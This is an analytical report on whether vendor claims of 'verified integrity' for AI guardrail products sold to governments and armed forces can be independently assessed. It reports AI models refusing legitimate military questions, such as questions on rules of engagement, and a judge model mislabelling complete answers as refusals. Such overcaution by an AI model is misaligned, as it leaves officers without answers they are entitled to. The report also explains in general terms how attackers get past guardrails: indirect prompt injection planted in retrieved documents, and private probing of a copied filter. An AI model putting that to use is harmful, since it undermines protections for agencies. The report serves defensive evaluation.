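# Can claims of verified integrity for government and defence AI guardrails be independently assessed?

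## What guardrail products do and what "verified integrity" can mean

An AI guardrail product is software that sits outside an AI model and inspects what users type, the documents the system fetches, the model's replies and, where the model can operate other software, the actions it attempts. The product can block any of these. NSS Labs, a laboratory that tests security products, calls the category "AI Protection Systems" and defines it by that position outside the model. Some sellers prefer the term "AI firewall". Many large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) also have their own safety training, which a guardrail product does not change. The product is a second layer of protection that a buyer can add to a model somebody else made.

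Governments buy these products, and at least one runs its own. Singapore's government technology agency offers its public servants a service called Sentinel, which combines third-party and in-house guardrails, according to GovTech Singapore's *Features & Roadmap*. Companies that sell to ministries and armed forces often describe their AI security as verified, validated or independently evaluated, and some use the phrase "verified integrity". Whether an outsider can check such a claim depends on what it asserts, and the phrase has at least four possible meanings. The differences between them become clear when one looks at what the software does with a single request.

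### One request, from prompt to log

Red Hat's *Secure Model Inference with F5 AI Guardrails* describes a demonstration assistant that the software company set up for insurance underwriters. AI Guardrails, a product from the American network-security company F5, screens the underwriters' questions before they reach the model. It checks each question against the policies the administrator has switched on, which cover prompt injection (text written to make a model ignore its instructions), personal data, toxic language and forbidden topics. If a question breaks a policy, the model never receives it and the underwriter sees an error message.

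A question that passes goes to the application, which searches the firm's manuals and filings for relevant passages and gives them to the model as context. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The model writes an answer, F5's software scans it, and the underwriter gets it if it breaks no policy. A log records which guardrails were triggered.

The retrieved passages join the request after the input check, and F5's ready-made prompt-injection package scans only prompts. In this set-up, an instruction planted in a manual can therefore reach the model without passing through the injection scan, leaving only the check on the answer. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from the chip maker NVIDIA, has a separate stage for this. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams* describes "retrieval rails" that filter the fetched passages before they enter the prompt. But the stage is optional,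 and NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists input and output checks as the most common ones. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets developers mark which part of a prompt its guardrail should evaluate, so that the check covers the user's words and skips search results and conversation history. There are sensible reasons to do that, but it also means that two agencies with the same product can have quite different protection.

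The underwriters' assistant only produces text. An agent, which is a model that can call other software to query a database or send a message, needs a further check on each call. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* describes "execution rails" that run before and after an action and examine both the arguments the model passes to the tool and the result that comes back. An agent may make many calls before it produces any final text for the output check. Unlike a bad answer, which a reader can disregard, a bad call has already happened by the time anyone reads about it.

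A genuine, correctly installed guardrail stops nothing if it is running in audit mode, which lets requests through and flags them for review. Red Hat describes this mode alongside two others, block and redact (mask the sensitive part and continue). Red Hat suggests audit mode for the first weeks of a rollout, and AWS has an equivalent for trying out settings.

### Rules, classifiers and judges

Behind each check is one of three mechanisms, and products commonly mix them.

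Fixed rules are the oldest kind of guardrail. An administrator lists words to block or writes a pattern that matches, for example, any employee number. Red Hat's examples for keyword rules include confidential project names and classified terminology. A rule gives the same result every time for the same text, and a reviewer can tell from reading it exactly which strings it will block. However, a rule that blocks a project's name will miss a description of the project that doesn't use the name.

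A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to estimate how likely a text is to be harmful. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a classifier that rates its confidence that a text falls into categories such as hate or violence as none, low, medium or high. The buyer then picks a filter strength, which determines which ratings lead to a block. The "low" strength blocks only high-confidence material, so text rated as medium-confidence hate goes through, while the "high" strength blocks even text with a low-confidence rating.

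In general terms, the classifier gives each input x a score s(x), and the product blocks x when s(x) reaches a threshold t. Two error rates follow:

- Miss rate: the share of harmful inputs for which s(x) < t, so that they get through.
- False-positive rate: the share of legitimate inputs for which s(x) ≥ t, so that the product wrongly blocks them.

Lowering t reduces misses but raises false positives. As long as some harmful texts score lower than some harmless ones, no choice of t brings both rates to zero, which is why GovTech Singapore, in its guidance to agencies, calls the trade-off inherent. The trade-off also makes a miss rate nearly useless on its own, since a product can reach zero by blocking everything.

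A small false-positive rate can be misleading too. Suppose an agency handles 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its guardrail has a miss rate of 2% and a false-positive rate of 1%. These numbers are invented but not unrealistic. The guardrail blocks 98 attacks and misses two, but it also blocks 999 of the 99,900 legitimate requests. More than nine in ten of its blocks are mistakes, and the staff who review them will soon learn to expect mistakes.

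The third mechanism is a second language model acting as judge. In F5's product, an administrator can describe in plain English what to forbid, and a scanning model, which needs its own graphics processor, decides whether a text fits the description. This is flexible, but it also brings in the judge's own quirks. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) reports using a judge model to count how often models declined soldiers' questions. The judge marked many complete answers as refusals, typically because the military content triggered its own safety behaviour and it lost track of the task. Applying a fixed rule first, a search for stock refusal phrases, and consulting the judge afterwards worked better. That judge was scoring a test, but a judge inside a guardrail reads the same kind of text and could go wrong in the same way. GovTech Singapore had a related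 problem when it tried to detect off-topic questions with classifiers that had seen few or no examples. The classifiers rejected many valid queries.

Nobody can tell which sentences a classifier or a judge will block by reading its parameters. A judge may even give different verdicts on the same text, since language models usually choose their words by sampling from a probability distribution. A tester can run a sample of inputs and report error rates, which hold for inputs that resemble the sample. Attackers look for inputs that differ from it, so there is a case for adaptive testing, in which the tester changes approach based on what the product blocks instead of working through a fixed list.

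### What sellers tell public-sector buyers

Vendors often claim more for guardrails than the mechanisms can support. In a post for government readers, F5 (2026) wrote that guardrails serve to "guarantee AI systems remain secure and function as intended". A filter that sometimes misses what it should catch cannot guarantee that. F5's brief for the same product, which the reseller Carahsoft hosts, makes a milder claim, offering compliance teams "confidence that AI operations meet regulatory requirements". HiddenLayer's *Securing AI for National Resilience*, addressed to government and defence, uses the heading "Ensure Operational Integrity" to mean protecting mission-critical systems from manipulation and compromise. Conexus' *The Only AI Platform Mathematically Safe Enough for Defense* makes a more extreme claim in its title, though for a data-integration platform rather than a guardrail.

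The phrase "verified integrity" comes from *Securing the AI-powered enterprise*, by the IT services company Cognizant, which says that models reach production "with verified integrity, not just a passed security review". The sentence closes a description of work on the model before launch: tracing where the training data came from, validating integrity, attacking the model to find weaknesses, and releasing it only with a signed attestation. Cognizant lists runtime guardrails as a separate service, so the phrase does not describe how well a guardrail performs. Cognizant also does not name an outside body that does the verifying.

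### Four things the phrase can assert

**Artefact integrity** means that the code, model weights and settings now running are the ones somebody approved, unaltered. Cryptographic signatures can confirm this, and so can remote attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which software is running on a distant machine. Federal News Network's *The missing component of government AI deployment* (2026), a commentary on federal AI, uses this sense when it calls for infrastructure that is "verified, not just trusted", and most of what Cognizant describes is also artefact integrity. The evidence is unusually clear, because the running files either match the approved ones or they don't, but it doesn't show whether the approved system works. A correctly signed filter can still miss attacks, and an AWS filter set to "low" strength can match its approved configuration exactly while letting through, by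 design, content it classifies as hate with medium confidence.

Conversely, a guardrail can become more effective after it has changed from the version that was tested. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the company periodically updates the models behind its guardrails, the updates apply automatically, and customers should keep testing. An update may well make the filter better at catching new attacks, but the customer is then running a different version from the one it tested.

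**Behavioural effectiveness** means that the product blocks what it should and lets through what it should. The evidence for it is a miss rate and a false-positive rate from the same test, at the same settings, with some adaptive testing. Laboratory scores, such as the 98.36% for F5 AI Guardrails, are evidence only for this meaning of verified integrity. *LionGuard 2* (2025), a paper on a moderation filter for Singapore, points out that such filters have limited effect where people mix languages, as Singaporeans do with English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. It reports that the Singaporean filter had a better F1 score than commercial and open-source filters across 17 datasets. The F1 score combines how much harmful material a filter catches with how often its blocks are right. The ranking deserves some caution because the developers tested their own filter, but it still seems true that a filter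 can score very well on standard English and leave gaps when a Singaporean ministry uses it.

**The vendor's own security practice** is how well the company protects its source code, build systems and customers' information. The evidence includes audits, certificates for the company's security management and its record of incidents. F5 is the clearest case of a vendor whose security practice failed while artefact integrity held. In October 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced that an attacker affiliated with a nation state had stolen part of the source code of BIG-IP, F5's line of traffic-management products, along with information about vulnerabilities. In a directive quoted in *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025), from FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal use, CISA warned of an "imminent threat" to federal networks. In F5's *Lessons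 we are learning from our security incident* (2025), its security chief conceded that the company's controls had been uneven. He also reported no evidence that the attacker had modified the source code or the build and release systems, a finding that two outside firms, NCC Group and IOActive, had reviewed and supported.

"No evidence of modification" is weaker than "unmodified", and F5 itself engaged the two reviewers. Still, it is a specific claim about a specific artefact, backed by named outsiders, which is more than most marketing offers. Neither the claim nor the reviews concerned AI Guardrails. A vendor could also have spotless internal security and still sell a poor filter.

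**Fitness for a mission** is a property of the whole deployed system, including the model, the documents, the access permissions and the people who act on the output. Confirming it requires tests on the actual tasks, monitoring after launch, and an assurance case, which is an argument from the collected evidence that the system is safe enough for this use. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, describes how a system can fail even when every component works. An AI tool can read sources that its user isn't cleared to see, and its summary reveals a protected relationship. A guardrail with the usual policies would pass the summary because it contains no toxic language or card number and involved no prompt injection. An assistant that only answers questions about published regulations, with no access to tools or secrets, might be fit for its purpose even with a mediocre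 filter, because an attacker who got past the filter would gain very little.

### Who does the verifying

The word "verified" leaves open who did the verifying. Standards bodies have established terms for the possible assessors. *Conformity Assessment Basics*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes assessment by a first party (the supplier), a second party (the purchaser or user) and a third party, which is independent of both and has no stake in the deal. Government has a further role where regulation requires assessment.

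*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) sets out what each party can issue. A supplier can publish a declaration that its product meets stated requirements. When a third party makes that statement, it is called certification. Accreditation is a third party's formal recognition that a laboratory or certifier is competent to do its work. A test report only supplies information on which someone may later base a statement, and the supplier may have run the test itself.

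Authorisation is a government official's decision to accept the risk of running a particular system in a particular setting. Certificates and test reports may inform the decision, but the official can also authorise a system with known flaws because the mission requires it.

Sellers use these terms loosely. Virtualitics' *The category leader in AI-native readiness solutions for defense* advertises "IL4 – IL6 Accreditation", referring to the Pentagon's grades of data sensitivity. Permission to handle data of a given grade is closer to an authorisation than to accreditation in the standards sense. Seekr's *Know which model to trust, and prove it* says that its tool "independently evaluates" AI models and agents, but explains that customers run it on their own data against their own criteria. This is second-party assessment with purchased software. It is independent of the model's maker and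 may be exactly what a careful agency needs, but no third party has assessed anything. Singapore's government both makes and uses Sentinel, so its tests of its own in-house guardrails are first-party tests, however diligent its staff.

Carnahan and Phelps add two cautions that apply to guardrails. First, a supplier's declaration generally suits cases where the consequences of failure are low, or where penalties and recalls can deal with bad products. Second, a standard has to cover the property the buyer cares about. For example, a standard that covers only a coffee pot's cord cannot establish that the pot is electrically safe. Similarly, a certificate for a vendor's security management does not establish that its guardrail catches attacks. Certification schemes often rely on surveillance, meaning repeated checks that keep the original statement valid, but guardrails can change quickly between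 checks. F5 says it adds more than 10,000 attack patterns a month to the library behind its product, so the product would change many times between yearly retests.

In a stricter sense, "verified" means that engineers have proved mathematically that a program meets its specification. A National Academies chapter on software assurance ranks this method, called formal verification, as the most effective technique available. It requires an exact specification, which engineers can write for a rule that blocks nine-digit numbers, but nobody has one for what counts as "harmful".

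### What changes in government and defence

Secrecy makes third-party assessment harder. An outside laboratory usually cannot see the classified prompts and documents that a guardrail will handle, and the list of blocked words may also be secret. The laboratory has to test on substitute material, and someone with clearance then has to judge how far the results apply to the classified material.

Many of these systems also run on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. F5's *AI security for air-gapped networks* warns that when attack databases stop updating, defences become "progressively blind". Staff carry policy updates for F5's own product across the gap and apply them by hand. Between updates, the guardrail stays exactly as approved but becomes less effective, so strict controls on changes increase the risk that it will be out of date.

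The adversaries include states, which have the patience and money to study one product for a long time. After the BIG-IP theft, CISA was concerned that the stolen source code would let the attacker find flaws and develop targeted exploits. Similarly, someone who obtains a copy of a guardrail's filter can test inputs against it in private, as often as they like, and send only the ones that work. The miss rate on a fixed list of known attacks is therefore a poor guide to what such an attacker would achieve.

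Both misses and wrongful blocks can do serious harm. A miss may release classified material or set off an unauthorised action. The harm from a wrongful block is easier to overlook. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark that puts military questions to language models, found that outright refusals were rare. Qwen 3 Next 80B declined nine questions, or 1.7%. But refusals tended to cluster in high-consequence cases, such as when the rules permit an engagement or how to handle detainees. The benchmark tested models without guardrail products, but a guardrail's wrongful block would have the same effect on the officer who asked. An average false-positive rate of 1% would not show which questions were blocked.

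## F5 AI Guardrails and its laboratory score of 98.36%

F5 can support its claims for AI Guardrails with a test result from an outside laboratory. On 23 March 2026, F5 (2026) announced that SecureIQLab, a company that tests security products, had sent the product 19,679 adversarial inputs in ten categories and that it had blocked 19,356 of them, a score of 98.36%. Carahsoft, the reseller, offers the findings to its customers as F5's *AI Guardrails Security Efficacy Validation Report*, and F5 repeats the number of test cases on its sales page, *AI Security with evidence*.

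F5 has given a count of inputs and misses, which is more than the other sellers quoted so far have offered. How well the count measures behavioural effectiveness depends on which inputs SecureIQLab sent and how it set up the product.

### The published scores

| Category | Blocked | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic output protection | 99.72% | 0.28% |
| Harmful content and bias | 99.67% | 0.33% |
| Prompt injection | 99.33% | 0.67% |
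| Sensitive data leakage | 99.01% | 0.99% |
| Excessive agency (unauthorised use of tools) | 98.68% | 1.32% |
| Unsafe outputs | 95.7% | 4.3% |
| Four further categories | not on F5's public pages | |
| All ten | 98.36% | 1.64% |

F5's announcement gives only the top five rows. All five are above the overall score, so the other five categories must together score below it. F5 gives a sixth score, for unsafe outputs, on the page where it offers the full report for download. If the ten categories were of equal size, the four unpublished ones would average about 97.9%, but F5 does not give the sizes.

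The lowest published score is for a check on the model's output. The insurance assistant described earlier relied entirely on this kind of check to stop an instruction planted in a manual.

### What F5 has not made public

F5 commissioned the test. It says on the download page that it "engaged SecureIQLab" and had no part in the design or execution. It does not mention a fee. Having an outside laboratory write and run the test is better than having a vendor test itself, but a vendor that commissions a test can usually decide whether to publicise the result, and F5 chose which category scores to put in its announcement.

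The full report sits behind a download form. On its public pages, F5 does not state which version SecureIQLab tested, who configured it, which policies were on or how the laboratory chose its inputs. These details matter because the product's administrator can write custom rules and switch off whole policies. A notice in a later press release from F5 (2026), about a different SecureIQLab test, states that the findings hold only for the specific versions, configurations and scenarios tested, and that the laboratory does not "endorse, certify, warrant, or guarantee" any product. A buyer who doesn't know the version and configuration behind the 98.36% cannot tell whether it applies to the product on offer.

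SecureIQLab has been more open in the past. Its *2024 Cloud WAAP CyberRisk Validation Report* (2024) on F5's web firewall is free to read, links to the method and compares F5's scores with a group average. The laboratory also runs a multi-vendor programme for AI security products, which its *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* describes as "non-commissioned".

The most serious gap is the lack of a false-positive rate. F5 describes all 19,679 inputs as adversarial, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%. F5 does not say whether SecureIQLab measured wrongful blocks separately. Vendors often omit this rate. *Gate AI* (2026), which compares one detector with its competitors' published results, found that it was the metric those competitors published least.

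Even a well-balanced filter can wrongly block many requests. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that compares 18 guardrail models, identifies PolyGuard-8B as one of the few with a good balance. When judging prompts, PolyGuard-8B still missed 9.58% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 9.11% of the safe ones. At the latter rate, the agency in the earlier example would wrongly block about 9,100 of its 99,900 legitimate requests a day.

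Testers can disclose much more than F5 has in just a few pages. LatticeFlow AI's *Cybersecurity Guardrails Assessment Methodology* (2025) names the source of its attacks and lists the settings for each guardrail, including the version number and policy level of one commercial product. The company, which sells AI evaluations, measured wrongful blocks with about 5,400 ordinary user prompts and names the eight collections they came from. Anyone with access to the same products could repeat most of the assessment. Its weakness is that the attacks come from a public dataset, which the makers of the guardrails could also have used.

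### What 323 misses imply

SecureIQLab's inputs are a sample, and another sample drawn in the same way would have given a slightly different score. The usual 95% confidence interval for a proportion p measured on n inputs is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.9836 and n = 19,679, the margin is 0.18 percentage points. The interval runs from about 98.2% to 98.5%, which puts the miss rate between about 1.5% and 1.8%.

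F5 says that the number of test cases ensures "statistical confidence in the results", and it does so for sampling error. But the interval covers only inputs drawn in the same way as those in the test. It does not account for an attacker who writes a different kind of prompt, or for a ministry that works in another language. Testing ten times as many inputs from the same source would shrink the interval to about a third of its width, but a buyer would learn nothing more about either case.

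The formula also assumes that the inputs are independent. A tester can produce a large set quickly by writing many variations on a smaller number of templates, and F5 does not say whether SecureIQLab did so. If the set consisted of about 1,000 templates with 20 variations each, and the variations on a template always passed or failed together, the test would provide about as much information as 1,000 independent inputs. The interval would then widen to roughly 97.6% to 99.1%.

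A miss rate describes a single attempt, and attackers can make many. If every attempt had the same chance m of getting through, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be:

1 − (1 − m)^k

With m = 0.0164, the chance reaches 50% at 42 attempts and 81% at 100.

Real attempts are not independent, so the figure of 42 can be too low or too high. A classifier with fixed settings normally gives the same text the same score, so sending one blocked prompt 42 times is in effect one attempt. The calculation therefore overstates the danger from careless users and crude scripts. But a skilled attacker learns from each block and keeps whatever works. An input that gets through once will probably get through again, including at other agencies that run the same product with the same settings.

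An attacker can also concentrate on a category where the guardrail is weak. It misses 4.3% of unsafe outputs, so 16 independent attempts give an even chance of at least one success. The same chance takes nearly 250 attempts for toxic outputs. For the state adversaries that governments face, the estimate of 42 attempts is probably too high.

### How many clean trials a stronger claim needs

An agency that handles classified material might want a miss rate below 1 in 10,000. The rule of three gives the size of test that could support such a claim. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses at all in n independent trials is (1 − m)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for m gives:

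m ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

So a tester who sees no misses in n trials can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 trials without a miss, or about 47,000 if one input gets through. SecureIQLab's test was too small to support the claim, since even a perfect run on its 19,679 inputs would have shown only that the miss rate was below about 1 in 6,600.

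The trials also have to be representative of what the product will face. Testing thirty thousand easy prompts only supports a claim about easy prompts. Making the trials representative is harder than running enough of them, because nobody has a list of future attacks to sample from.

The same rule applies to false positives. *AgentRedBench* (2026) reports no false alarms in 110 legitimate cases and gives an upper limit of 2.7% (3/110). F5 (2026) was less careful in August 2026, after the later SecureIQLab test, when it advertised "100% false positive avoidance" for its web firewall service. The press release mentions 35 benign test cases. SecureIQLab also ran legitimate traffic throughout the test, so the claim may have a broader basis. But if it rests on the 35 cases, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 8.6%.

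### Two scores for prompt injection

F5's March announcement also covers a SecureIQLab test of AI Guardrails combined with F5's web application firewall. The laboratory ran roughly 40 test cases, with about 2,000 attacks and benign payloads in total, alongside ordinary business traffic. The total security score was 97.09%, based mostly on conventional web attacks. F5 also reports 93.4% false-positive avoidance but attributes it to the firewall, so neither March test has a published false-positive rate for AI Guardrails.

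The firewall alone scored 19% on attacks against the language model, and adding AI Guardrails raised this to 97%. This is in some ways more useful evidence than the 98.36%, because it compares the same system with and without the product. It suggests that AI Guardrails stops many attacks that a conventional firewall lets through.

However, the combined system blocked 95% of prompt injections, compared with 99.33% in the larger test. Its miss rate was therefore 5% rather than 0.67%, more than seven times as high. One would expect the combined system to do better, since it had an extra layer.

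Chance may explain some of the difference. F5 does not say how many of the 2,000 or so payloads were prompt injections. If there were 20, a single miss would give a score of 95%, and a filter with a true miss rate of 0.67% would have about a one in eight chance of missing at least one. If there were 100, the same filter would have less than a one in a thousand chance of missing at least five.

A more likely explanation is that the tests used different kinds of injection. On its download page, F5 labels the 99.3% as "direct" prompt injection, where the user types the malicious instruction. The 95% refers to the prompt-injection entry in a list of risks from OWASP, a software-security non-profit. That entry also covers indirect injection, where the instruction is in a document or web page that the model reads. Indirect attacks seem harder to catch. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites research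 in which several production detectors failed on them. F5's ready-made injection package would be especially likely to miss them because it scans only prompts. F5 has not published a breakdown that would confirm or rule out this explanation, and the versions and settings may also have differed.

In August F5 announced a third figure from the same laboratory, 100% on prompt injection and improper output handling (passing on a model's output without proper checks). That test compared web firewalls from several vendors, and F5 does not say in its press release whether AI Guardrails was switched on. A buyer checking how well F5 stops prompt injection can therefore find SecureIQLab figures of 99.33%, 95% and 100%, all from within five months.

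### Public prompts and new ones

Researchers publish large collections of attack prompts. Developers can train their filters on these collections, and testers can use the same collections to measure the filters. A filter may then score well on prompts it was trained on and do much worse on new ones.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, measured the difference by running ten publicly available guardrail models on 1,445 English prompts, of which 1,300 came from published collections and 145 were new. The table gives the results for five of the models. The two accuracy columns are Young's. The other two are calculated from the study's published figures and count only harmful prompts. The last column gives ranges because Young does not report the ten harmless new prompts separately.

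| Model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B (Alibaba) | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B (Allen AI) | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37–45% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B (IBM) | 84.8% | 46.9% | about 82% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B (IBM) | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46–53% |
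| LlamaGuard-3-8B (Meta) | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19–27% |

The accuracy figures exaggerate the fall for some models. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless, and a lax filter gets those right by letting them through, while nearly all the new prompts are harmful. LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy falls 26 points, but it caught roughly a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. The three strongest models did perform worse on the new prompts, as each caught more than 80% of the harmful public prompts but half or fewer of the harmful new ones.

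The exact size of the drop is uncertain. The new set is small, with a margin of error of about eight points, although that is far too small to explain Qwen3Guard's result. The paper's list of sources adds up to 1,545 prompts instead of 1,445. More importantly, the new prompts came from the study itself and may simply have been harder. Young acknowledges a possible bias towards attacks that seemed likely to succeed, and also accepts that the results cannot prove that the models had trained on the public prompts.

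None of the ten models is F5's, and Young left out commercial services because their terms restrict adversarial testing. Outsiders need permission to run this kind of test on products sold under such terms, so the public has only the tests that vendors allow or commission.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, avoids the problem of purpose-written prompts by using only existing ones. Fomin, who works for the security vendor Zenity, assembled 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and trained classifiers to separate malicious prompts from benign ones using a language model's internal signals. Researchers usually test such a classifier on prompts held back from each dataset. Fomin also held back whole datasets, one at a time, to test the classifier on prompts from a source that was not in its training data.

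The measure was AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen benign one. The AUC was 0.996 with the usual method and 0.912 when whole datasets were held back so that the source was new. The classifier therefore ranked about 4 pairs in 1,000 wrongly in the first test and about 88 in 1,000 in the second. Across four language models, the gap between the two methods ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

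The cause seems to be that each dataset has a recognisable style. A separate classifier could identify the dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Since several of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, a classifier can often get the answer right just by recognising the source. Fomin tried several standard remedies, and none closed the gap. These were research classifiers, so the size of the gap may differ for a commercial product. But the flaw is in the testing method, so it could affect a laboratory's results for any product if the laboratory uses familiar datasets.

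Some developers report the problem themselves. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) discloses that its guardrail model for prompt injection caught 99.9% of attacks in a Russian test set, part of which was in the model's training data. Removing the overlapping prompts barely changed the score, but the paper still warns against treating it as an independent estimate. *Gate AI* adds that well-known injection datasets are almost certainly in the training data of any modern detector built on a large pretrained model.

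A product can even be too lax on one test set and too strict on another. In Young's study, Google's ShieldGemma-9B passed 95.9% of harmless prompts but caught only 32.2% of harmful ones. On *TRACE*, the ShieldGemma models had far more false positives than misses.

All of these tests use fixed lists. Adaptive testing is more demanding, and Fomin cites a 2025 study in which adaptive testers got past twelve recent defences. Mindgard's *The Guardrail Credibility Gap* notes that vendors routinely claim 95–98% accuracy and advises buyers to ask which datasets trained the classifier and how much the test overlaps with them. Mindgard is a security vendor with an interest in raising such doubts, but the questions are sensible.

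F5's own researchers reached a similar view before the company published its score. *Adversarial poetry and the efficacy of AI guardrails*, which F5 published with its December 2025 rankings, discussed Young's results and reported a similar pattern in F5's own work, where models did substantially better on public attack datasets than on new variations of the same attacks. It concluded that testing on held-out data, meaning prompts the developers have never had access to, "should be a priority for any risk assessment". F5 has not said on its public pages whether any of SecureIQLab's 19,679 inputs were held out in this sense.

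## Comparative laboratory tests of guardrail products

Comparative tests put every product through the same procedure, and the laboratory usually decides what to publish. A test of one product, like the one F5 commissioned, cannot show whether a rival would have done better on the same inputs. Two laboratories in Austin, Texas, set up comparative testing programmes for guardrail products in the spring of 2026. SecureIQLab, which produced F5's score of 98.36%, wrote its test plan in March, and NSS Labs released a methodology in April.

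Neither programme seems to have produced public results yet. In its launch announcement, SecureIQLab (2026) promised results before Black Hat USA, a security conference held in August, but none seem to have appeared by early October. NSS Labs had posted none by the end of June and seems to have posted none since. For now, government buyers can consult only the two programmes' plans and the results of related tests on web and cloud firewalls.

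### SecureIQLab's 32 scenarios

SecureIQLab's test has 32 scenarios, 24 of which concern security. Eight of the security scenarios cover user inputs, including direct, indirect and disguised prompt injection, card numbers and floods of requests. Thirteen cover outputs, such as leaked personal data, dangerous code, invented citations and unsafe tool use. The other three cover retrieval, including documents with hidden instructions.

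The remaining eight scenarios test for false positives, using harmless prompts that look like attacks. These include training material that discusses prompt injection, a malicious message quoted for analysis, a 16-digit number that isn't a payment card, and a personnel policy on harassment. An intelligence analyst might paste something like the quoted message into an assistant every day. But none of the eight scenarios covers a military subject, so a product could pass them all and still block an officer's question about the rules of engagement.

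SecureIQLab will install each product with the vendor's recommended default settings, turn on all generally available protections that are in scope, and add no custom rules. It will disclose any deviation. This removes the doubt about configuration that applies to F5's score, although an agency that writes its own rules will be running a different configuration from the one the laboratory tested.

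Under the plan, the laboratory will run predefined test cases with automated scripts and supplement them with manual attacks. In a separate announcement, SecureIQLab (2026) described a testing platform whose AI agents generate and adapt scenarios during testing. Results from these two approaches are hard to combine in one score. A fixed list of attacks makes the comparison fair but is little guide to how a product would handle a persistent attacker. If the attacks adapt to each product, the products face different attacks, and a gap between their scores may be partly luck. Reporting the two kinds of result separately would solve this, but SecureIQLab doesn't say in the plan whether it will.

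The scoring gives credit for logging an attack as well as for blocking it:

| What the product does with an attack | Credit |
|---|---|
| Blocks it and logs it | 100% |
| Blocks it without a useful log | 75% |
| Lets it through but logs it | 25% |
| Neither blocks nor logs it | 0% |

The score rightly gives credit for logging as well as blocking, since a security team cannot investigate an attack it never hears about, but this means it is not a block rate. A product that blocks every attack but fails to log four in ten would score 90% (0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 75%). So would a product that logs every attack but lets 13.3% through (0.867 × 100% + 0.133 × 25%). An agency trying to keep classified material from leaking should much prefer the first product. A guardrail left in audit mode, which stops nothing, could still score 25% by logging every attack.

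SecureIQLab also weights the results by risk and "enterprise relevance", but the plan doesn't give the weights. The credits apply only to attacks, and the plan doesn't explain how blocking a harmless prompt affects the score. Buyers will need the counts of blocked attacks and blocked harmless prompts, not just the overall score.

### What the plan leaves out for defence

SecureIQLab excludes from its tests standalone firewalls for AI agents and for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to outside tools. One scenario checks whether a product stops unsafe tool use caused by manipulated output, but SecureIQLab notes that it does not assess full agent systems. This is a serious gap for an armed force that wants agents to query databases or send orders.

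The plan also excludes model training pipelines and fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a buyer's own data. If a ministry fine-tunes a model on its own reports, somebody could compromise the model by tampering with those reports. SecureIQLab tests only for poisoned material that enters through prompts or retrieved documents, so a high score would not be evidence that the model behind the guardrail has not been compromised.

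These exclusions are reasonable for a first test of commercial products, and the laboratory states them openly. The plan doesn't mention air-gapped networks either, and one part of the scoring could count against a product built for them. SecureIQLab grades ease of deployment separately from security, and gives full marks only to products that work in the cloud, on the customer's premises and in a mix of the two. A product that works only in limited environments gets 25%. That grade isn't relevant to a defence buyer with a single closed network.

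### Who pays and who can withdraw

SecureIQLab describes the programme as non-commissioned and says that it funds the work itself. However, vendors must buy the rights to use their results in marketing, and SecureIQLab sells licences for badges from its other comparative tests. A vendor with a poor score has little reason to buy either, so the laboratory stands to earn more when more products do well. There is no evidence that this has affected its scoring, and it has published some very low scores in other tests.

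SecureIQLab also does commissioned work, such as its *AT&T Cybersecurity XDR Validation Report* (2024). F5, one of 18 vendors under consideration for the comparative programme, announced its own commissioned score two days before SecureIQLab announced the programme. F5 may have learned from the earlier work how the laboratory tests, which would give it an advantage over rivals without that experience. SecureIQLab declares no known conflicts of interest in selecting vendors, but the plan does not mention F5's commission.

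The selection criteria favour market leaders, challengers that industry analysts have noticed, and newcomers that ask to take part. The list includes Google, Palo Alto Networks, Cloudflare and HiddenLayer, but not AWS, Microsoft or NVIDIA, all of which offer guardrails. The timetable allows for both software from vendors that volunteer and software that the laboratory buys itself.

Each vendor sees its own results before publication and has two weeks to dispute them with evidence. SecureIQLab retests where it confirms a configuration error, applies any change in scoring to every vendor, and has the final say. Disputes help catch badly installed products, but they mostly correct errors that lowered a vendor's score, because vendors have no reason to report errors that raised it.

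Vendors can also ask to withdraw until the dispute phase ends, by which point they know their scores. SecureIQLab accepts only three grounds: the product is out of scope, it isn't generally available, or publication would not serve the public interest. The last is broad, and the laboratory decides when it applies. A vendor that withdraws after testing appears in the report as "Tested, not published", so readers at least know that a result exists.

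### The AMTSO standard

SecureIQLab says its plan complies with a testing standard from AMTSO, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, whose members include both testers and security vendors. AMTSO's compliance report (2025) on a test by another laboratory, MRG Effitas, lists the criteria. Testers must notify vendors, share the test plan, explain where their attack samples came from and let participants check how their products are configured. They must also name the product versions in the final report and disclose conflicts of interest and how they paid for the test. F5 discloses less than this on its public pages about its own score.

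The criteria cover how a laboratory conducts and reports a test. The laboratory has to explain how it chose its attacks, but the attacks don't have to be difficult or resemble what a foreign intelligence service would try. A laboratory could therefore meet all the criteria with a test that every product passes.

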